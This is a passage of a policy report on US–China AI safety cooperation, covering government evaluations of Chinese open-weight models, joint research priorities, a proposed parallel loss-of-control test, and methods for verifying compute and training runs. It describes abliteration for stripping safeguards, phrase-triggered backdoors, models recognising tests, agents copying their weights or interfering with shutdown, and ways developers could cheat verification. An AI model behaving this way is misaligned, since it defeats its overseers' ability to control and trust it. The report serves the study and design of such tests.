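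None of these evaluations includes a comment from the Chinese developer, and neither the developers nor Chinese officials appear to have responded publicly in any detail. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's hacking abilities in a later release, but it is unclear whether the July test influenced that change.

Chinese commentators have been more willing to attack American threat assessments in general. In September 2026 the magazine Beijing Cultural Review translated a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In its introduction, the magazine said the "security threats" in the report served to lobby the American state to suppress China. The magazine was responding to a think tank's policy proposals, not to CAISI's measurements, but its response suggests how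 a Chinese reader might receive the measurements too.

### Tests run from China

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the clearest example of testing from China that includes American models. Its first report, in 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It looked at the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia runs existing benchmarks to score how capable a model is and how safely it behaves. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

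In that first report, the GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk indices and were the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods. CAISI had found much the same difference between American models and DeepSeek's. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, because Concordia has no obvious reason to favor American companies.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version can change the scale, so this rise does not necessarily mean that the models had become several times more dangerous.

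Concordia does not explain in its summary of the first report how it got access to GPT and Claude. API access would have been enough for the benchmarks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers it in mainland China. Concordia's monitoring of American models is therefore fragile, since it stops if a developer closes the account. CAISI can't lose access to DeepSeek's weights in this way because they are already published.

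The Chinese state's best-known tests do not seem to involve American models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for the 2026 round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. CAICT gets access because the companies volunteer. The tests also cover products, including AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build models.

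In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 Chinese models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. According to ChinAI's summary, CAICT found in the second quarter of 2026 that AI agents generally produced acceptable content, apart from some invented facts, but often behaved harmfully in other ways. These findings would be useful to American researchers worried about the same agents, but CAICT makes most of its results anonymous, so a foreign tester often cannot tell which model to examine.

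### What open weights allow

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 illustrates how testers use open weights. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its customers. They reproduced the results Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks, which showed that they had set the model up properly. Z.ai was not involved and could not see what they asked the model.

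Anyone with enough hardware can repeat these steps on exactly the same model. A downloaded copy doesn't change or disappear between tests, as a closed model may, so a laboratory in Beijing could check an American result a year later. But size is becoming an obstacle. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for most university laboratories to run themselves.

Open weights also let researchers remove a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by a technique called abliteration. In abliteration, researchers compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, identify a pattern that goes with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not use abliteration on GLM-5.2, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

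CAISI did not report any study of GLM-5.2's internals. All its tests measured answers and actions, which it could also have measured through an API, though less privately. UK AISI has a team that uses open weights for some of its research on models' internals. Such research could help with models that recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem that behavioural tests handle badly. So far, published government evaluations have made little use of the ability to study internals, which is the main scientific advantage of open weights.

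### What open weights leave out

A downloaded model comes without the filters that its developer may run around the hosted service. CAISI warns that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API could give different results, especially on safeguards. In CAISI's safeguard tests, the American models had their outer filters on, so CAISI was comparing American products with Chinese weights without filters. That comparison is fair if the worry is a criminal who downloads the model, but it provides little evidence about whether Z.ai protects its ordinary customers.

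In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research tested Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3 with its filter on and the published weights with no filter. But step-by-step reasoning was also on for the hosted version and off for the published weights. Any difference in results could come from the filter or the reasoning setting, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect.

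The weights do not include the training data either, so testers can rarely tell whether a developer trained the model on the questions in a public benchmark. This is one reason CAISI keeps some of its own test questions secret. Without the training data, it is also hard to settle accusations about where a model's abilities came from. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) charged that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Z.ai or DeepSeek could answer such a charge far better with training records than with the weights.

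The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For example, a model could contain a backdoor, which leaves its behavior normal until a particular phrase appears in its input. Testers who have the weights can search more thoroughly for the phrase but may still miss it. They also learn nothing directly about models that a company has built but not yet released, which may matter most in a crisis.

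### Whether such testing is cooperation

CAISI's evaluations are not cooperation as Bucknall and colleagues define it, because the two sides have not agreed on a goal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first evaluation as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also cites DeepSeek's compliance with CAISI's requests for help with hacking and scams as part of a case against Chinese models.

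The tests can still make people safer. A company that builds an agent on DeepSeek's models needs to know how easily someone can hijack it, whatever Lutnick's motives, and DeepSeek can use the finding to fix its next model. But if the testers showed a Chinese developer their findings before publishing them, the developer would have more reason to trust the criticism, and the testers would learn things from the developer that they cannot get from the weights.

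Advance notice would help most between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights. For Kimi K3, that period lasted up to 11 days. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could still have strengthened the model's refusals for everyone or delayed the release. The institutes published their findings at most four days before the weights came out and mentioned no earlier warning to Moonshot. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, which would leave developers hardly any time to respond.

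If testers tell a developer what they found, the developer might fix the model's answers to those particular questions and leave the underlying weakness alone. Sharing methods has a similar problem, since a secret test loses its value once the developer can train on it. This problem is already partly solved, because ExploitBench is public and CAISI runs it with Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI publishes. For their secret tests, the institutes could give a Chinese developer the scoring rules and some sample questions and withhold the rest.

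Giving developers a right of reply would take even less effort. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 sets Z.ai's published claims beside its own measurements, but CAISI chose the claims, and the report includes no reply from Z.ai. Z.ai might have wanted to explain, for instance, which filters it runs on its own service, since CAISI did not test them.

DeepSeek has shown that a leading Chinese developer will accept outside criticism on some terms. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. American developers have a comparable relationship with UK AISI, which has tested some of Anthropic's models before release. No Chinese developer is known to have made such an arrangement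 with CAISI, and any that did so after the "adversary AI" announcement would probably have trouble explaining it to Beijing.

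## Which joint safety research needs no access to the other side's models?

Researchers in the two countries can work together on many safety problems without access to each other's models. They might write a common definition of an AI incident, study how an inspector could measure the computing power used in a training run, or design a test that each side runs on its own models. This work still carries some risk, because researchers may teach a rival something useful.

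### Four areas and four risks

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues sorted these problems into four areas and asked how risky cooperation would be in each. Verification is research into ways to confirm claims about a model, a training run or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to computing clusters. Evaluations are safety tests of models.

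They considered four risks:

- The work could advance the frontier, making AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival in particular, so that the leading country loses some of its lead.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, could reveal their weak points.
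- It could give a partner openings for harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
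| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is above moderate. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on any of the four.

Verification is well suited to joint research because it confirms an existing claim and doesn't have to uncover anything new. To check a developer's claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset, the two sides don't need to find out what else it was trained on, and they can agree beforehand exactly what the check will reveal. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used also does nothing to improve the model.

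Most of the remaining risk comes from building and using the verification tools. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. Engineers who design a check into a chip may need to know how the chip works. A partner could hide a flaw in a jointly written verification program and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this last risk by developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

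Protocols are even better suited to this kind of cooperation because they mostly record what everyone in the field already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, and who should hear about it, without either revealing a secret. They could also agree on standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defences confidential, as countries have done with international encryption standards.

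The main danger with protocols is political. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then used these rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers regard such cases as exceptions and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

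Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A cluster of chips meant for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, though partners who share the machines are more likely to notice. Software for testing models is less risky to share. Britain's Inspect, for example, reveals nothing about British computer networks.

Evaluations pose a problem for cooperation because finding the limits of a model's abilities, which testers call elicitation, takes skills that can also be used to improve the model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of hacking or biological knowledge also draw on sensitive information from specialists. Joint testing may require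 access to the model as well.

### How far to trust the ratings

Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a government could not use the table alone to set priorities. A shared definition of an AI incident carries hardly any risk, but it won't prevent accidents until both countries use it to report incidents. Better ways to test models that behave well only when they recognise a test would help developers in both countries now, and might justify taking more risk.

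The differences between areas are also small. Verification and evaluations differ by half a step on three of the risks and have the same rating on openings for harm. The authors rated the areas by judgement rather than with a scoring formula, so a half-step difference is a weak basis for policy.

Risk can vary more between projects within one area than between the areas themselves. Two laboratories need not share anything sensitive to test whether models make false or biased statements, but they might have to share a great deal to design a tamper-proof check for AI chips, even though the first project is an evaluation and the second is verification. It would make more sense for a funder to assess each proposal against the four risks than to approve or reject whole areas.

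None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and a Chinese panel might have rated some areas differently. Cai Cuihong objects to risk-assessment rules that the United States alone defines, and such rules are a kind of protocol. Checks built into chips might also seem more dangerous to the Chinese government if American companies designed the chips.

The ratings probably overstate the danger of ordinary academic work. When an American laboratory publishes a new elicitation technique, every laboratory in China can use it, whether or not the paper has a Chinese co-author. A joint project also shares what the partners don't publish, such as failed attempts and practical know-how. That matters more when the partners are government institutes or leading developers, which publish less of what they know than universities do.

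### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese researchers contributed much more to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a list of the technical problems its contributors consider most urgent. The first edition came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July. The writers collected proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar reviews, then revised their draft over several rounds of comments from the steering committee and participants.

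Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese organisations: Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Four work at American organisations, including Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The rest are from Singapore and Canada. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, also works at Concordia AI.

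The other contributors include staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Huawei is on the Entity List, but its employee still helped write a public document with people from OpenAI. CAICT sent two people, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also took part. Nobody from CAISI, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai is listed.

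The contributors use the phrase "area of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share at little cost to themselves. They take the idea partly from Bucknall and colleagues and compare it to the way Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. They apply the phrase, or something close to it, to these areas:

- thresholds for deciding when a risk is unacceptable
- filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data
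- ways of managing the risks of open-weight models
- hardware that can prove what computation someone is running without exposing trade secrets
- shared reporting of incidents
- common technical standards for identifying AI agents and letting them communicate
- better tests of dangerous abilities.

The last item is the clearest difference from Bucknall and colleagues, who were wary of evaluations. The contributors in Singapore had more reason to want them. By 2026, several developers had said their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping someone make a biological weapon, and models had become better at recognising when they were being tested.

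Training-data filters look especially promising for work between the United States and China. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but restoring knowledge the model never learned is harder. In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on biological hazards out of a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. An American laboratory could give such a filter to Moonshot without seeing Kimi's weights. However, a filter that recognises weapons instructions well might also help someone find them, so the partners would have to be careful about who received it.

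The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth division, societal resilience, because incidents had shown that prevention often fails. This division includes faster repair of software flaws and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers in both countries could work together on either without access to anyone's model. A new companion report also sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

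The contributors agree that these problems matter, but they do not agree on which should come first. They took part as experts, and the document does not commit their employers or governments to fund any of the work.

### Parallel testing, step by step

In parallel testing, each side runs an agreed test on its own models at home, and the two exchange only methods and results. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to know how likely their countries' models are to escape human control. They agree on two tasks for an AI agent in a sealed simulation.

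In the copying task, which measures ability, the testers tell the agent to copy a file that stands in for its weights to a second simulated computer and start a new copy of itself there. The shutdown task measures behaviour. Partway through routine work, the agent finds a notice that its operator is about to switch it off, and the testers record how often it interferes with the shutdown.

| Step | What crosses the border | What stays at home |
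| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agree on the design | Descriptions of the tasks, scoring rules, limits on time and attempts | What each institute knows about its own country's unreleased models |
| 2. Share the code | The program that builds the simulation and scores each run | Weights, and any private versions of the tasks |
| 3. Compare set-ups | Scores and full records for an open-weight model that both institutes have downloaded | Details of each institute's computers |
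| 4. Test the closed models | Nothing | Weights, instructions to the model, records of what it did |
| 5. Exchange results | Scores, number of runs, settings | Everything else about the models |

At step 2, the institutes could publish the code, which would keep it outside American export rules and China's draft catalogue. Developers could then train on it, so the institutes might publish only the simulation and keep some of the tasks private.

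Step 3 guards against mistakes. If both institutes run the test on gpt-oss and one gets 30 per cent while the other gets 50, their set-ups differ. They can compare records to find the difference, since neither has a reason to hide what a public model did. CAISI checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 in much the same way.

Even with identical code, the institutes may put unequal effort into elicitation. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing the copying task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 per cent, while one that allows ten will report about 65 per cent, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. The institutes can fix the number of attempts in advance, but they can't fix how hard each team works on its instructions to the model, and each may be reluctant to find that its own country's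 best model is dangerous.

Bucknall and colleagues would hesitate to share elicitation techniques. The institutes could require a minimum set of published techniques and let each team add its own. They would then exchange the scores from the minimum set, which would be comparable but might be too low.

An institute could also lie, reporting that its model interfered with the shutdown in 2 per cent of runs when the true figure was 20 per cent, and the other institute would have no direct way of knowing. The Chinese would have to take more on trust, because the Americans could repeat the test on Chinese open-weight models but the Chinese could not repeat it on Claude. Methods for proving that a score is genuine without handing over the model are still at an early stage.

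Even honest scores can mislead. If a model never interferes in 200 runs, its true rate of interference could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (the rate at which 200 clean runs would happen one time in 20), which is high for a model that people use millions of times a day. The model may also have recognised the test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If two institutes use the same test, it could mislead both in the same way.

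Tests with hazardous questions are the hardest to share. The copying task is fairly harmless as long as the agent has permission to use the second computer. If it had to break in, the code would amount to a hacking exercise, and China's proposed controls on tools for finding software flaws might apply. Biology questions, even without answers, could suggest to a terrorist what to research.

The US and Chinese institutes could agree on the format and difficulty of test questions, then each write its own secret set. Each would run its set on the same open-weight model. If that model scored about 40 per cent on both sets, the institutes could compare scores for their closed models without sharing any questions. The comparison would be rough, because two sets of questions can be equally hard for one model but not for another.

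A loss-of-control test therefore seems a better starting point than a biological one. The institutes could share nearly all of the method, and each would gain a test that outsiders had checked for flaws, even if it didn't trust the other's scores.

### How much joint research exists

There seems to be no recent count of AI safety papers with both American and Chinese authors. Bucknall and colleagues use a data series in which China is the leading foreign partner of American authors, but it omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

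Newer figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, count each country's English-language papers separately. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. The number grew by 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China over that period, which shows that American safety researchers have far more potential Chinese partners than they had in 2019. Joint papers are included in both totals, so the figures do not show how many there were.

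The best recent count of US–China collaboration across AI as a whole comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. For *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Will Knight of Wired used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to go through the papers. He found 141 that involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. He also found that 106 Chinese papers used Meta's Llama, so open-weight models support a good deal of research that involves no American co-author.

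Joint US–China work on AI grew quickly before it stalled. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication data, cites Stanford University's finding that the number of US–China papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. The study also links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning from 2020 to 2024 to a decline in US–China work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications, describe a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a split into American and Chinese networks.

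### Why joint research has slowed

American policy is the obvious suspect. In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* dates the peak of joint research on critical technologies to 2019 and concludes that policies to protect research from China are having an effect. (The United States was still China's largest research partner.)

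The decline in co-authorship coincided with the security policies, but that does not prove that the policies caused it. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) compares 20 fields and finds that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in every one between 2018 and 2022, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The paper attributes the decline to the growth of research within China.

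The share of a country's papers with foreign co-authors can fall without anyone ending a partnership, because domestic output can grow faster. If a country publishes 1,000 papers, 100 of them with foreign co-authors, and then doubles its output while the joint papers stay at 100, the share falls from 10 to 5 per cent. But domestic growth cannot explain a fall in absolute numbers. Scientific American reported that the number of researchers with posts in both the US and China dropped by more than 20 per cent from 2019 to 2021. The pandemic made that decline worse, so the drop does not show the effect of policy alone.

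Researchers' accounts suggest that fear plays a part. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China for *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that people overreact to be on the safe side, and that his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Ren had seen very few joint projects, if any. Knight's count of 141 papers shows that such projects still exist, but it cannot include those that people decided not to start.

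Funders add to the pressure. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered an audit in August of ties with institutions on the 1286 list, then announced on 19 October that the universities concerned had "fully mitigated" those relationships. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was coercing American institutions into taking sides.

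### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly turned away authors whom US law did not require it to exclude. The conference matters a great deal to Chinese researchers. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor, according to figures cited by The Wire China.

The NeurIPS Foundation, based in San Diego, said in the handbook for authors it published on 23 March that the conference could not provide peer review, editing or publishing to organisations under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that, as Wired reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, included the Entity List and another list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The rule would have shut out Huawei and Tencent, whose researchers regularly present at NeurIPS,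 even though the Entity List does not cover published research.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott on 27 March. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Some researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who contributed to the Singapore Consensus, refused to review papers for the conference.

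The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, said that the link covered far more organisations than the law required, and replaced the link. The handbook still requires compliance with American sanctions, which bind the foundation because it is based in the United States. The Transmitter reports a similar correction in 2004, when the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

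CAST did not change its position after the apology. It had withdrawn funding for Chinese scientists to attend, and it said it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared doing so would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

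NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. A Chinese researcher may present a joint safety paper there without breaking any American rule, but the American co-author will probably get more credit for it at home.

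## How could one side check the other's claims without seeing its models?

Suppose a Chinese institute reports that its country's best model interfered with its own shutdown in 2 per cent of test runs. An American institute must either trust the figure or try to check it without running the model. Verification methods use evidence from the chips that trained the model, the electricity they used, the records of the training run and the people who did the work. Rivals can study these methods together fairly safely, but most are not ready for use, and the most precise ones still require somebody to hold the weights.

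### What there is to check

A government that made an AI deal with a rival would want to know where the rival's AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for large training runs, and how the resulting models did on safety tests. These three goals appear in *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to delay superintelligent AI until someone can build it safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers a fourth question, whether anyone is doing research that an agreement forbids.

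Chips can be hard to find because they are small and will run in any building with enough power. Finding them doesn't show what they are used for, because from the outside a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. A developer could also cheat on tests by testing a safer version of a model than the one it sells, or by writing code that sends every question about safety to a safer model.

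Forbidden research is the hardest of the four to detect because it needs little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from experiments using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed the "six layers of verification" that later papers build on in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. An inspector starts from what a developer declares and has to confirm four things: that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that the developer has no secret data centres. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so a strict audit of declared training runs is worth little if the developer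 can train elsewhere. The paper covers only large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

### Finding the chips

Advanced AI chips can help prove where they are, because each contains a secret key it can use to sign messages. In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a short challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

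*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the location check would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. A rough version has already worked on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. An owner can still distort the result by adding delay, or by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. The check also can't locate a chip in a shipping crate.

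Inspectors can visit instead, but they need to do more than read labels. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing copied serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A cheaper option is to pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest US embassy.

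Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that could be working within about a year. All ten are meant to enforce American export controls, so they would let Washington check whether exported chips had been diverted but give Beijing no information about data centres in the United States. The same is true of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. Under a mutual agreement, chips in the United States would also have to respond to location checks from a server that China trusted.

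Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably pick out data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s or more. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd beside a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

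These limits assume the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, nobody can entirely rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger would be hard to conceal. At 40 per cent of its top speed, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. That was the threshold above which the Biden administration wanted to control a closed model's weights.

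Sales records narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. They admit that their figure of 10,000 rests on one analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. But some proposals would need them to do far better. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the early development of superintelligence. It would require monitoring clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s.

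### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure how much electricity the chips use. If a developer declares work that should keep its chips busy for 60 days, but the meters show heavy use for 90, the inspectors know that about a month of computing is missing from the declaration, though not what it was for. Power use is only a rough guide to how many calculations were done, because a chip may perform anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the calculations it is capable of, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the program. A modest secret project could therefore go undetected.

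Inspectors could learn more by monitoring network traffic. Large training runs spread a model over many chips, which constantly exchange results, and a device on the cables can record a sample of that traffic. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the device can keep only a small part. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether the chips ran only the declared program. Inspectors would learn nothing from encrypted traffic unless the developer shared the key.

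A simpler approach is to monitor the line that connects the whole cluster to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that passes along this line without a processor that both sides trust. This matters because the United States and China would each suspect a processor made by the other. The method yields raw evidence about how the owner used the cluster, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use broke any rule.

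Another option is Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets a chip run a program both parties have approved, keep the data encrypted, and sign the result. It could prove that a test score came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But an American inspector relying on Huawei's version, or a Chinese inspector relying on Nvidia's, would be trusting a company from the country under inspection. Such features also have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component.

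### Checking the record of a training run

Inspectors could also audit a training run after it has finished. Shavit (2023) describes a four-step procedure for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model).

1. During training, the developer saves the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The stretch between two copies is one piece of the record.
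2. The developer puts the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspector. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work back from the string to the record, but changing a single number in the record would give a different string.
3. The inspector chooses some pieces at random, and the developer opens them. If they don't match the string, the developer has changed the record.
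4. Starting from the weights at the beginning of each chosen piece, someone repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

The two results never match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. The piece passes if the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the saved weights W and the recomputed weights W′ is below an agreed limit.

A commitment alone is weak evidence because a developer can just as easily commit to a false record. It only prevents the developer from changing the record after learning which parts the inspector wants to see.

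Suppose the record has 1,000 pieces, 10 of which are false, and the inspector picks 200 at random to re-run. Each false piece has an 80 per cent chance of not being picked, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. That leaves about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of pieces the inspector re-runs and the number that are false.

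| Pieces re-run, out of 1,000 | Cost, as a share of the original computing | Chance of a catch if 1 is false | If 10 are false | If 50 are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 370 | 37% | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 89 per cent chance of detection requires an extra cost of 20 per cent. Shavit expects developers to accept 1 per cent much more readily, but the inspector would then usually miss all ten false pieces.

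A clever cheat would also falsify as little as possible. Baker and colleagues describe an attack called "gluing", in which a developer presents the records of two real training runs as one. Every piece is genuine except the one at the join, so an inspector who re-runs 200 of the 1,000 pieces has a one in five chance of finding it. Running low-compute tests on every piece, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights, works better against gluing.

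Developers might also invent training data that appears to produce weights they already have. An inspector can block the known versions of this trick by making the developer train on the data in a random order. This defense doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces new data as it trains, which leading developers now use heavily.

Shavit proposes that chips store a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, to make sure that the developer hands over the records of all its runs. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and ask for the training record behind each hash. In 2023 he estimated that, with 10 million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency has 280 inspectors. But the world now has about twice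 as many advanced AI chips as he assumed, and most of them have no such logging system.

### Who holds the weights

The sampling calculation leaves out the hardest part of the procedure. To repeat even one piece of training, somebody has to load the weights saved at its start, because a hash of them isn't enough to train from. Weights saved late in training are nearly the finished model, so an inspector who took them away would have what the developer wanted to protect. If the developer repeated the training itself, it could claim that the results matched even if they didn't.

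Shavit proposes a sealed facility with no connection to the outside, containing a small group of chips that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues explain how rivals might share one. The inspecting side provides, guards and operates the computers, so the developer can't rig them. The developer's side controls the surrounding rooms, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. If the inspectors left with only a pass or fail for each of 1,000 pieces, they would carry away 125 bytes, far too little to reconstruct a model with trillions of weights.

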